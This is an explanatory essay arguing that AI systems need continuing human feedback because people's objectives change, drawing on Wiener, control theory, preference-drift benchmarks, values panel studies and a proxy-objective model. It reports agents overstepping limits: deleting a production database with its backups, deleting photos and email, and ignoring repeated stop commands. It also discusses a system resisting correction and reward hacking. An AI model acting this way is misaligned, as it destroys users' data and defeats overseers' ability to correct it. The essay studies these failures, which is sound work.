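# Why AI systems need ongoing human feedback because human objectives change over time

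## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The case for ongoing human feedback is an argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. People change their minds, but an AI system will keep following its old instructions unless it receives new information. According to the argument, a system can therefore serve people over a long period only if they can keep correcting it.

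*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on simulated users whose lives change over six months of conversation. One of these users runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she wants someone to listen and not lecture. The assistant offers her an image of artisans patiently restoring a temple mural, and she tells it to "keep that vibe next time." Her restaurant has a fire in October and the community helps rebuild it, then in November she wins a national heritage award. On 4 December, the night before a live radio debate about rezoning her block, she asks for a confidence boost. An assistant that follows the September instruction tells her a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, but she now wants a plan on one card, with an opening line, a housing figure and a compromise to close on.

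The designers decided for themselves that her preference had changed, and a sceptic could reply that heartbreak and a zoning debate simply call for different answers. Still, the example isolates the problem well, because an assistant can remember everything she said and still misjudge what she wants now. All 25 models in the main test picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers, though the average excess was modest (29.2% of wrong answers, against an expected 25%).

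### Terms

An objective is what a person wants an AI system to bring about, either as an end or as a step towards one. The restaurant owner may have had the end of feeling steadier in both September and December, but the step towards it changed from a story to a plan. A fixed objective is one that people give a system once and do not revise while it acts.

Textbook accounts treat the objective as part of the machine. BBVA OpenMind describes a consensus in the field around the rational agent, which perceives and acts to achieve its objectives as fully as possible. But a person has to supply the objective, and usually supplies a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that the system optimises. For example, the people who run a video site may want viewers to have a good evening, but the system optimises minutes watched because those can be counted.

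A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, such as one point per minute watched, and developers train the system to score highly on it. Developers often can't write this rule by hand, so they train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human judgements. For a chatbot, people compare two answers, the reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot trains on those predictions. The reward model therefore reflects what people preferred when the judgements were collected.

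Li and colleagues write *R*(*x*, *r*; *u*ₜ) for how well a reply *r* suits the user in a context *x*, where *u*ₜ is the user's state at time *t*. The assistant never observes *u*ₜ. It has only the conversation history, *H*ₜ, from which it computes a score, *s*(*r* | *H*ₜ, *x*). If a preference has changed and the score still depends on the old value, the assistant ranks replies by "a reward the user no longer holds." Preference drift is the change over time in what a person prefers, as distinct from random variation in their answers. Someone who rates the same film 3 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, for example, has probably not changed their preference. A stale preference is one the system still acts on although the person no longer holds it.

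Feedback is information from people, during or after a system's actions, that can change what the system does next. Examples include a thumbs-down, a rewritten draft, and a press of the stop button. A passing remark may also count. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work mentions, months later, having broken a leg playing basketball, but says nothing about the bicycle. That remark is feedback on next week's commuting plan only if the assistant connects the injury to cycling.

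### Wiener on machines that outrun their critics

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against a common public belief of the time that because people build machines, they can change what a machine does whenever they like. He thought this was wrong even for machines much less intelligent than their makers. A machine can work faster than anyone can follow, so people may understand what it did only long after it has finished. Their criticism, though possible in theory, then comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts too slowly stops the car only after it has hit a wall.

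Sixty-six years later, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with every backup. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's objectives had not changed, so the incident supports Wiener's point about speed but not the claim that human objectives change over time.

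Wiener also distinguished the power to stop a machine from the knowledge that it is time to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up, because the brain receives no report of the body's position. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects and classifies 695 incidents, which include examples of both problems. One user, like the patient with ataxia, lacked feedback. The user had asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. An alignment director at Meta could see an agent deleting her email, but her repeated stop commands had no effect. More than 200 messages had gone by the time she got to her computer and killed the process.

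Wiener's example of a bottle factory illustrates the problem of missing knowledge. The owner programs the factory for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted the business. An off switch would not have helped, since the owner had no reason to use it sooner.

A less famous passage in the article, about the checkers programs of the day, comes closer to the problem of change. These programs could learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, but they were clumsy in the end game because most of them used the same strategy at every stage. That strategy worked on a crowded board, where direct attack matters, but not once few pieces remained and the problem was to manoeuvre into position. The programs were still trying to win, but they used a measure of good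 play that suited an earlier part of the game.

Wiener warned that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it." People can therefore be safe either by getting the purpose right or by keeping the ability to interfere. Wiener did not discuss people whose purposes change. When they do, getting the purpose right at the start is no longer enough, because it can become wrong later.

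### A car without sensors

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, supplied that step in an essay on human-AI interaction. Shah gives the example of a car that must drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. A programmer could in principle plan the whole drive in advance by predicting the weather, the movements of every other car, the friction of every stretch of road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel. In practice, the predictions contain errors that compound along the route. Sensors make the task far easier because the car can detect that it has strayed and correct its course.

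Control theory, which studies such systems, has theorems that support this intuition. For many motion tasks, engineers can design a feedback controller that provably reaches its goal even when an adversary pushes against it, as long as the strength of the push is limited. A plan computed in advance and carried out without feedback will typically fail under some push.

In Shah's comparison, a fixed objective corresponds to the route computed in advance, and information about what people want corresponds to the sensors. Human values shift as new technologies and circumstances arise, and these shifts are the disturbances that the controller must correct for. Shah concludes only that any proposal for aligning AI should have some way to learn what people want in radically different circumstances, which need not require human input every few seconds. Shah also limits the need for feedback to systems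 that act on their own for a long time without having learned a person's values completely in advance.

Shah also notes a limit to the comparison. The driver knows the destination and only has to stay on the road, whereas people do not fully know their own goal. They therefore cannot always give adequate feedback. Someone also has to look after the process of working out what they want, including the risk that they will be manipulated during it.

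The comparison is also loose because wind pushes the car off its route to Los Angeles, whereas a change in what people want changes the destination. A car can stay in its lane while heading for the wrong city, so instruments that track progress on the original task will not catch the error, and the system needs feedback from the people it serves. The theorems' guarantee also does not automatically transfer, because it assumes bounded disturbances, and people's wishes may change quickly compared with how often the system receives feedback.

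### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. People's objectives change over time, in ways that nobody can fully write down in advance.
2. A system with a fixed objective therefore comes to act on a stale preference.
3. Feedback carries the information that the system is missing.
4. The weaker the feedback, the longer the system acts on the stale preference and the larger the error grows.

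So a system that acts for people over a long period needs continuing feedback from them.

The words "in advance" in premise 1 limit the argument to changes in objectives that nobody could have programmed beforehand, such as those caused by a fire or a broken leg. A household that wants 20 degrees by day and 16 at night changes its objective twice a day, but it doesn't need to give feedback because a timer can hold the whole pattern.

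One of Wang and colleagues' incidents is a real example of Premise 2. The owners of more than 20,000 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, made them private or deleted them. Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning cached copies, which included passwords and internal software. The owners had even signalled their change of mind by altering a setting, but the change never reached the cache.

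A small experiment by Li and colleagues supports premise 3. They gave two recent models only the conversations relevant to a changed preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% of 200 questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon answered 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The errors were therefore due at least partly to missing information, though GPT-6 Astra still answered about half the questions incorrectly.

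A system can thus receive new information and still not act on it. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 125 tasks in two forms. The models solved 58% to 64% of the tasks outright when the final version came in a single message, but only 18% to 26% when they had to recover it from a conversation full of replaced and withdrawn requests. Length alone does not explain the drop. The average score was 0.778 for a single message and 0.734 for a conversation with the same number of turns but no revisions, compared with 0.469 for a conversation with revisions. Some of this failure looks repairable. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) added a step that checks each draft reply against what has changed in the user's life, and raised accuracy on Chao and colleagues' test from 0.395 to 0.736.

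In premise 4, the strength of feedback means how frequent, prompt, accurate and complete it is, and whether it can stop or redirect the system. Weak feedback causes more harm because the person's objective has longer to change and the system has longer to act on the old one. Unwanted bottles are a nuisance for a week but can cause bankruptcy if they keep coming for six months. Wang and colleagues find that giving an agent more autonomy means its user is involved less often, and that whoever deploys the agent decides how often. Their incidents cannot show how fast the harm grows, because the collection includes only publicly reported failures.

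The argument also needs two premises that its short form leaves out.

5. The system accepts correction.
6. The system does not shape the feedback that it receives.

Shah's essay gives a reason to doubt premise 5. If a system always maximises its current estimate of what people want, any later revision is a loss according to that estimate, so switching off the process that revises it looks like a good plan. Premise 6 fails in a way that is harder to notice. If a car talked its passenger into preferring Fresno, the passenger would give only sincere approval on arrival.

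### Two neighbouring problems

People often use the word "drift" for a different fault, in which the person's objective stays the same but the system departs from it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move gradually away from its original objective. Wang and colleagues' collection includes the case of a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. The business was meant to make a profit throughout, but customers talked the agent into cutting prices and giving away goods, it bought a live fish, and the business went broke.

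Goal drift and failure to keep up with a user's changing goals call for nearly opposite treatment. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* recommends countering goal drift by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to ignore every other pressure. An agent that follows this advice literally will also ignore a user who has changed their mind. A customer's plea for a discount and an owner's new pricing policy both reach the agent as text, so it is hard for the agent to tell which person has the authority to change its objective. Wang and colleagues put both faults in one category, behaviour that departs from the agent's intended role or from what the user currently wants. Feedback can help with either. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) applies control theory to keeping an AI's values stable while it improves itself, rather than to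 tracking a person's changing goals.

An objective may also be wrong from the start. Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. He never wanted the money on those terms, so the wish went wrong even though his wants hadn't changed. Mathematical results on why fixed proxies fail also concern this kind of error.

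The bottle factory's objective could have been wrong from the start or become wrong later. If the owner wanted profit but programmed in productivity, it was wrong on the first day, and one good correction at any time would have fixed it permanently. If the bottles sold well until demand fell six months ago, the objective was right until then. In that case, stopping production deals with this fall in demand, but the owner will also need to hear about the next change.

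## How and how much human objectives change

Premise 1 is that people's objectives change in ways nobody can fully write down in advance. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as a change, because people ask for something new for several different reasons.

### Five explanations for one order

Suppose that in January a woman tells a meal-ordering assistant to get her healthy food. For two months it orders salads and grilled fish. One evening in March she overrides it and orders a burger and fries.

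| Explanation | What happened | What to order next week |
|---|---|---|
| New means to the same end | She wanted to lose weight and has taken up running to do it | Burgers are fine while she keeps running |
| New information | She learned that the salads, with their dressing, have more calories than the burger | Whatever really has the fewest calories |
| Change in what she values for itself | She now cares less about a long life and more about enjoying her meals | Food she enjoys |
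| Dependence on context | She has always eaten burgers when watching football with friends | Salads, except on match nights |
| Noise | She was tired and tapped the first item on the screen | Salads |

The order is the same in every row, so an assistant that sees only her orders can't tell which explanation is right. Unlike context and noise, new means, new information and new values produce preference drift, because she now wants something she didn't want in January. If she always wanted burgers on match nights, her January instruction was incomplete rather than out of date, and she could have given the whole pattern at the start, as the household with the heating timer did.

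Waiting helps to some extent, because a lasting change shows up in order after order, while a tired slip does not keep recurring and a match-night burger comes back only on match nights. But to find out what kind of lasting change it is, someone has to ask what would reverse it. If she would return to salads once the restaurant changed its dressing, she was acting on information about the dressing. If she would return to them after a knee injury stopped her running, then running had become her new means of staying healthy. If she had stopped caring about her health, neither change would bring her back. The answer affects how much the assistant has to relearn. New information about a dressing leaves the rest of what it knows about her intact, but a change in her values casts doubt on what it knows about her breakfasts and perhaps her holidays.

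Asking people for their reasons can also change their minds. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about which of two patients should receive a kidney. When they had to give reasons, two interviewees changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count. Another said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then noticed that those hours were affecting the choice because they seemed to indicate the patient's quality of life. Reflection had connected work hours to something the interviewee cared about, without the interviewee learning a new fact or obviously adopting a new value.

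The table also leaves out temptation. After a bad day, the woman may deliberately order the burger and regret it by bedtime. More data on her orders will not show whether the assistant should help her get what she wants that evening or help her keep her January resolution.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. They showed online participants pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as the years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list, child dependents, drinking and past violent crimes.

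Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The sessions were about two days apart on average, and the study lasted up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

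Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that differ from their usual answer. Someone who picks patient A in eight showings out of ten has an instability of 20%. The average ranged from 6% to 20% across the six comparisons. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher when the features were evenly balanced. A participant who tossed a coin every time would score about 34% to 38%, depending on the number of sessions. People's answers were therefore well short of random even on the hard cases, but an instability of 20% is more than half the coin-tossing rate.

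Instability was also higher among people who considered more features and, to a lesser extent, among those who took longer to answer. An earlier and much smaller study, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues' *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also linked instability to difficulty and response time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. This seems too strong, because noise would also cause switches mainly in difficult cases, where a person is almost indifferent between two patients and a slight influence can change the answer. Their figure also combines switches between sessions with switches within a single session, although few people are likely to change their moral views in 22 minutes.

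Model instability comes closer to measuring lasting change. For each person and each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that estimates how heavily each feature weighed in the 60 choices. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random comparisons and counted how often the predictions matched. Model stability is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

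If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it suggests that the disagreement wasn't all noise, since pure noise would make sessions two days apart disagree as much as sessions eight days apart.

The researchers then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

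| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Narrowed in the same way, but from a broader start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

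AI models were least accurate at predicting the last group, the people who were unstable on both measures. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both. For a language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Noise alone could produce these gaps, because random choices can't be predicted.

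The increase in errors over time is harder to explain by noise. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of choices since training in three of the four cases, and the increase narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Their regression estimates imply that a network trained on the first session got roughly 24% of this group's choices wrong at the start and 31% after 240 choices. For the most stable group, the figures were about 14% and 17%. So a model of a person's moral choices can become measurably less accurate within about a week, although most of its errors were there from the beginning.

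Even this rise doesn't prove that anyone's moral views changed. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have been getting tired of the task, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from choices alone, and also need people's reasons. The fitted models may also misrepresent how people decide, which *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) treats as a separate problem from changing preferences and noise. Suppose someone rejects every patient with a violent crime unless that patient has children. A model that only adds up weighted features cannot express this rule, so its weights will vary with the patients who happened to come up in a session,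 and the person will look inconsistent even if they applied the same rule every time.

The participants were also laypeople deciding imaginary cases, so their answers did not affect whether any real patient received a kidney. Transplant doctors may be more consistent. A study lasting two weeks at most also provides little evidence about the changes that matter for a system that serves someone for years.

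### Whether people can foresee their own change

If people could predict how their objectives would change, they could include the changes in their original instructions to an AI system. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people are bad at this. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, mostly through the website of a French television show. In the first study, some people filled in a personality questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

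The result was the same for the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success, and for simpler preferences, such as favourite food, music and hobby. In a smaller study of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Another group would pay only $80 for a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

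The psychology writer Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, points out that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed the same people forward to see whether their predictions came true. The gap between remembered and predicted change could therefore come from people exaggerating how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out with a separate American panel that had measured 3,808 people's personalities twice, about ten years apart. The two measurements correlated at 0.52. In their own sample, current personality correlated with remembered personality at almost the same level, 0.51, but with predicted personality at 0.65, which means that people predicted too little change. However, the panel used a different questionnaire, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jarrett also doubts the concert result, because people know how their old favourite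 band turned out and may have seen it many times since.

A more basic objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Someone who could become either shyer or more outgoing does best to predict no change. Berreby reports that Ellenberg applied the same point to preferences, since a person can without contradiction expect to change a lot and still expect to keep each particular favourite. Quoidbach and colleagues had asked a further 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and still found a gap between reported and predicted change. That answers the objection for personality, though not for values or favourite foods.

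Later work is mixed. According to *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change. Their expectation may have been sensible, since this pattern roughly matches how these traits develop with age. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) found that 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else on a list of 25 characteristics. But in panel data on 166,971 people, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. The Americans were rating people in general, though, not their own futures.

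The argument for feedback holds whether or not the illusion is real. People who wrongly expect to stay the same will leave their changes out of the instructions, and people who rightly expect to change but don't know how can't specify those changes. Only people who could predict the direction of their own change would avoid the problem, and the panel studies of values below show that knowing how the average person changes with age is not enough to make that prediction.

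### Fifty years of one moral attitude

Public opinion on same-sex relationships shows how far a moral attitude can move over decades. In the 1973 General Social Survey (*homosex* question), 1,053 of 1,504 Americans, or 70%, said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were always wrong. By 2010 the share had fallen to 46%, according to Christianity Today. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), which uses a different question, reports that the share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022. It then fell to 64% in a single year and was 62% in May 2026.

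Anyone extending the trend in 2022 would have predicted a further rise, but acceptance fell. Among Republicans it dropped by 21 points in four years, to 35%, while among Democrats it hardly changed.

National figures can change without anybody changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with other views replace them. Four years is too short for this to explain much of the Republican drop, although some people may have switched party. For a system that serves one person, only that person's changes matter. A system that serves the public, such as one that helps to allocate kidneys, will act on stale preferences whether people change their minds or are replaced by others with different views.

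### The objection from stable values

A critic can accept all of this and reply that people's basic values hardly change, so a developer could teach a system those values once and let it work out the rest. The evidence for stability is better than common beliefs about ageing suggest.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) introduced a way to distinguish lasting change from temporary fluctuation, using General Social Survey data from adults interviewed three times, about two years apart. If people update their views and keep the updates, their third answer should resemble the second more closely than the first. If they fluctuate around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a refined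 version of the test to 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted best in 71% of cases and lasting updates in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. The 2020 paper found exceptions in some questions about gay rights, so part of the national shift on gay rights came from individuals who changed their minds and did not change back.

Research on personal values shows a similar pattern. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years through seven surveys. The average correlation between people's ratings of the same value was 0.53 in neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. If all the movement between neighbouring surveys had been lasting change, it would have accumulated over the six intervals, and the 12-year correlation would have been about 0.02 (0.53 to the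 sixth power). The actual figure of 0.44 implies that most of the movement was temporary fluctuation or measurement error, and that lasting change was slow.

Other researchers read similar data as evidence against stability. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) analysed 10,860 people from the same Dutch panel and found that about half of the variation in values was within individuals over time rather than between them. But this half includes careless answers and passing moods. Steady individual trends accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation, and for about 3% to 6% in a German sample followed for 18 years in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023). A system given the trend in a person's values would therefore still be unable to predict most of that person's later answers.

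Real drift does occur. Between their late twenties and mid-forties, the German peace activists and sympathisers came to care more about social order, politeness and tradition, with an average rise from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Young adults change the most. In the Dutch study, the correlation between a person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.48 for Millennials, who were about 21 at the start, and 0.64 for baby boomers. The General Social Survey panels lasted only four years, too short to catch many of the events that change people. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that longer panels do show changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions, and proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but adults can still adapt.

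The critic is therefore mostly right about basic values, at least for people past their twenties and over periods of several years. This narrows premise 1 but does not refute it, because people rarely give an AI system a basic value as its objective. They ask for a meal, a commuting plan or a speech, usually as a step towards something else. As with the restaurant owner, these steps can change even if the person would still answer a values questionnaire the same way.

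The survey evidence also suggests that what people do changes more durably than what they believe. In Vaisey and Kiley's analysis, only the questions about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars showed lasting updates in all three panels. Lasting updates appeared in 50% of the data sets on religious behaviour, such as church attendance, and in 41% of those on socialising, but settled views fitted best in 86% to 91% of those on civil liberties, gender roles and trust in other people. Habits are closer to the instructions people give an assistant than opinions on free speech are, though they are not quite the same.

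The same evidence is also a reason not to make systems too responsive. If most changed answers are temporary, a system that treats each one as a new objective will often abandon a preference that the person still holds. For example, it would give the woman who tapped the wrong button burgers for a month. Methods that follow drifting preferences therefore need to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one, and the kidney study suggests that a record of choices will not be enough to do this.

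## What happens when an objective is fixed, and when it is updated

Premise 2 is that a system with a fixed objective comes to act on a stale preference. A fixed objective may also harm people whose basic values hold steady for years, as most adults' seem to. In the mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the person's values never change, yet a system that keeps following its first instruction can still leave that person worse off.

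### A proxy that covers only part of what matters

The model describes the world by *L* attributes that the person cares about, and *s*ᵢ is the level of attribute *i*. The person's utility, *U*(*s*), measures how good the state *s* is, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with *c*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where the constraint function *c* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum level, *b*ᵢ.

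The person can change the world only through the AI system. They give it a proxy objective that covers only *J* of the *L* attributes, because listing them all would take more thought and engineering than anyone can manage. The system then gradually changes the state in any way that raises the proxy, until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a site that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and their utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise A + B.

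Theorem 1 is that if the state settles at all, every omitted attribute settles at its floor. Suppose content diversity had settled above its floor. The system could cut diversity slightly and use the freed attention to raise ad revenue. The proxy doesn't include diversity, so the score would go up, which means the state hadn't actually settled. The same reasoning applies to every omitted attribute, no matter how much the designers care about it.

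### How a good instruction expires

This example applies the formulas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, but the figures are not from the paper. The site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, which gives a utility of 16. The example assumes that no attribute can fall below 0.

Suppose the system raises A and B together and lowers C and D together to compensate. Then A = B = √50·sin φ and C = D = √50·cos φ, where the angle φ starts at about 8 degrees and reaches 90 when C and D are both 0. If φ rises by 10 degrees a week, the site changes as follows.

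| Week | A and B, each | C and D, each | Utility | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 16.0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.24 | 19.1 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3.7 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 5.27 | 4.72 | 19.97 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 2.63 | 18.4 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0.23 | 14.6 | 0.07 | 2.17 |

Sensitivity is the extra utility the person gets from one more unit of resources spent on an attribute. It equals (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*c*/∂*s*ᵢ), which is 1/(2*s*ᵢ) in this example, so an attribute matters more at the margin when there is less of it.

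At the start, attention to revenue or engagement (A or B) benefits the designers seven times as much as attention to diversity or well-being (C or D), so "raise A and B" is a good instruction. During the fourth week the site reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is at its maximum of 20 and all four sensitivities are equal. After that, following the same instruction lowers utility. By week 8, attention to C or D would benefit the designers about 30 times as much as attention to A or B, but the system keeps raising A and B until it reaches (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

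The designers' utility was A + B + C + D throughout, but the most useful thing to ask for changed as the world changed. The survey evidence also pointed to goals staying the same while the steps towards them went out of date. One cause, shown in the model, is that the more a system achieves of one thing, the less the person needs more of it.

Utility also rises and then falls when real systems are trained. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found this pattern when they trained systems against a simplified reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says this happens for a somewhat different reason, because training pushes a model towards the kinds of output that the proxy scores unreliably. The same thing can happen after training, when a system generates many answers and keeps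 the highest-scoring one.

### How much worse off the person can be

Under Theorem 2, for any level of utility, however low, the system will eventually reduce the person's utility to that level or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute, provided that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, compactness here means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. The condition holds, for instance, if sensitivities fall towards zero as attributes grow, each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, and no attribute's marginal cost gets close to zero.

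A two-attribute example from Neth makes the theorem concrete. Utility is happiness plus beauty (*x* + *y*), the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. With a floor of 0 for beauty, the system ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. Now lower the floor to −10. The system will give up all ten units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility drops to about −5.7. With a floor of −100 it drops to about −96. (The recommender site can't show losses like this, because in its formula a negative attribute, once squared, uses up resources instead of freeing them.)

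Neth uses the same example to argue that Theorem 2 proves less than it seems to. With the floor at 0, a person who starts at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25, but one who starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to 4.25. The theorem applies when floors are low, and in practice they may not be. The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail for people with such utility functions.

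He proposes a different condition, that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave the person worse off than at the start. The condition is more plausible than compactness, and it is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender site doesn't meet it, because the other three attributes could still add up to 17.3 with diversity at 0, but the site still ends below 16.

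A floor also doesn't protect people if they need more than the minimum. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies Theorem 1 to an economy where a powerful AI maximises consumption of some goods but not others. If the omitted good is fresh water or oxygen, the AI has no reason to supply it, and people die once the supply drops below what they need to survive, which may be well before it reaches zero.

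None of these results shows how soon the harm occurs. In the recommender example, the timing depends entirely on the assumed rate of 10 degrees a week.

### Reviewing and replacing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene. After every interval of length δ, the person checks how the state has changed and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. On the path in the table, a person who first checks at week 4 and switches the system off keeps a utility of 19.97, compared with 14.6 for one who first checks at week 8.

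However, reviews alone do not guarantee that the person gains anything. Proposition 3 covers the worst case, in which a system raises a proxy attribute by a tiny amount while destroying an omitted attribute arbitrarily fast. The system is doing what the person asked, because the proxy goes up, but running it for any length of time could end in a loss. The best guaranteed result is therefore a gain of zero, which the person gets by switching the system off immediately.

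A better guarantee requires assuming that the system is efficient, meaning it never wastes resources. It may still reduce diversity, but only to increase revenue or engagement. The person can then use Theorem 3 to choose the proxy, by including the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. An efficient system will move resources to where they do the person more good. The sensitivities change as the state moves, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance moved, while the gain grows in proportion to the distance, so the gain is larger for a short enough move. The current state therefore has a safe neighbourhood around it, in which any efficient change that raises the proxy also leaves the person better off.

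Proposition 4 turns this into a rule for how often to review the system. If the system changes the world at a speed of at most ε, it can change it by at most ε × δ in the time δ between reviews. As long as that change stays within the safe neighbourhood, the person is better off at each review than at the one before. A system that works twice as fast therefore needs reviews twice as often. This formalizes Wiener's worry that machines may act too fast for people to criticize them in time.

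For the recommender site at (1, 1, 7, 7), the safe neighbourhood has a radius of about 8.5, and 10 degrees a week is a speed of about 1.75. Reviews up to 4.8 weeks apart are therefore safe. On the path in the table, utility stays above 16 until week 7.4, but the guarantee also has to cover less balanced paths. An efficient system could increase revenue by reducing only diversity, and the whole gain would already be used up at (7, 1, 1, 7).

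Steady improvement may not lead to the best state, and the guarantee ends once the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as the least sensitive included one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine reviews with a second safeguard, a system that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. On its own, this safeguard prevents harm but may also prevent progress. If the site has to keep diversity and well-being at 7, no attention is left to raise A + B above 2, so nothing changes.

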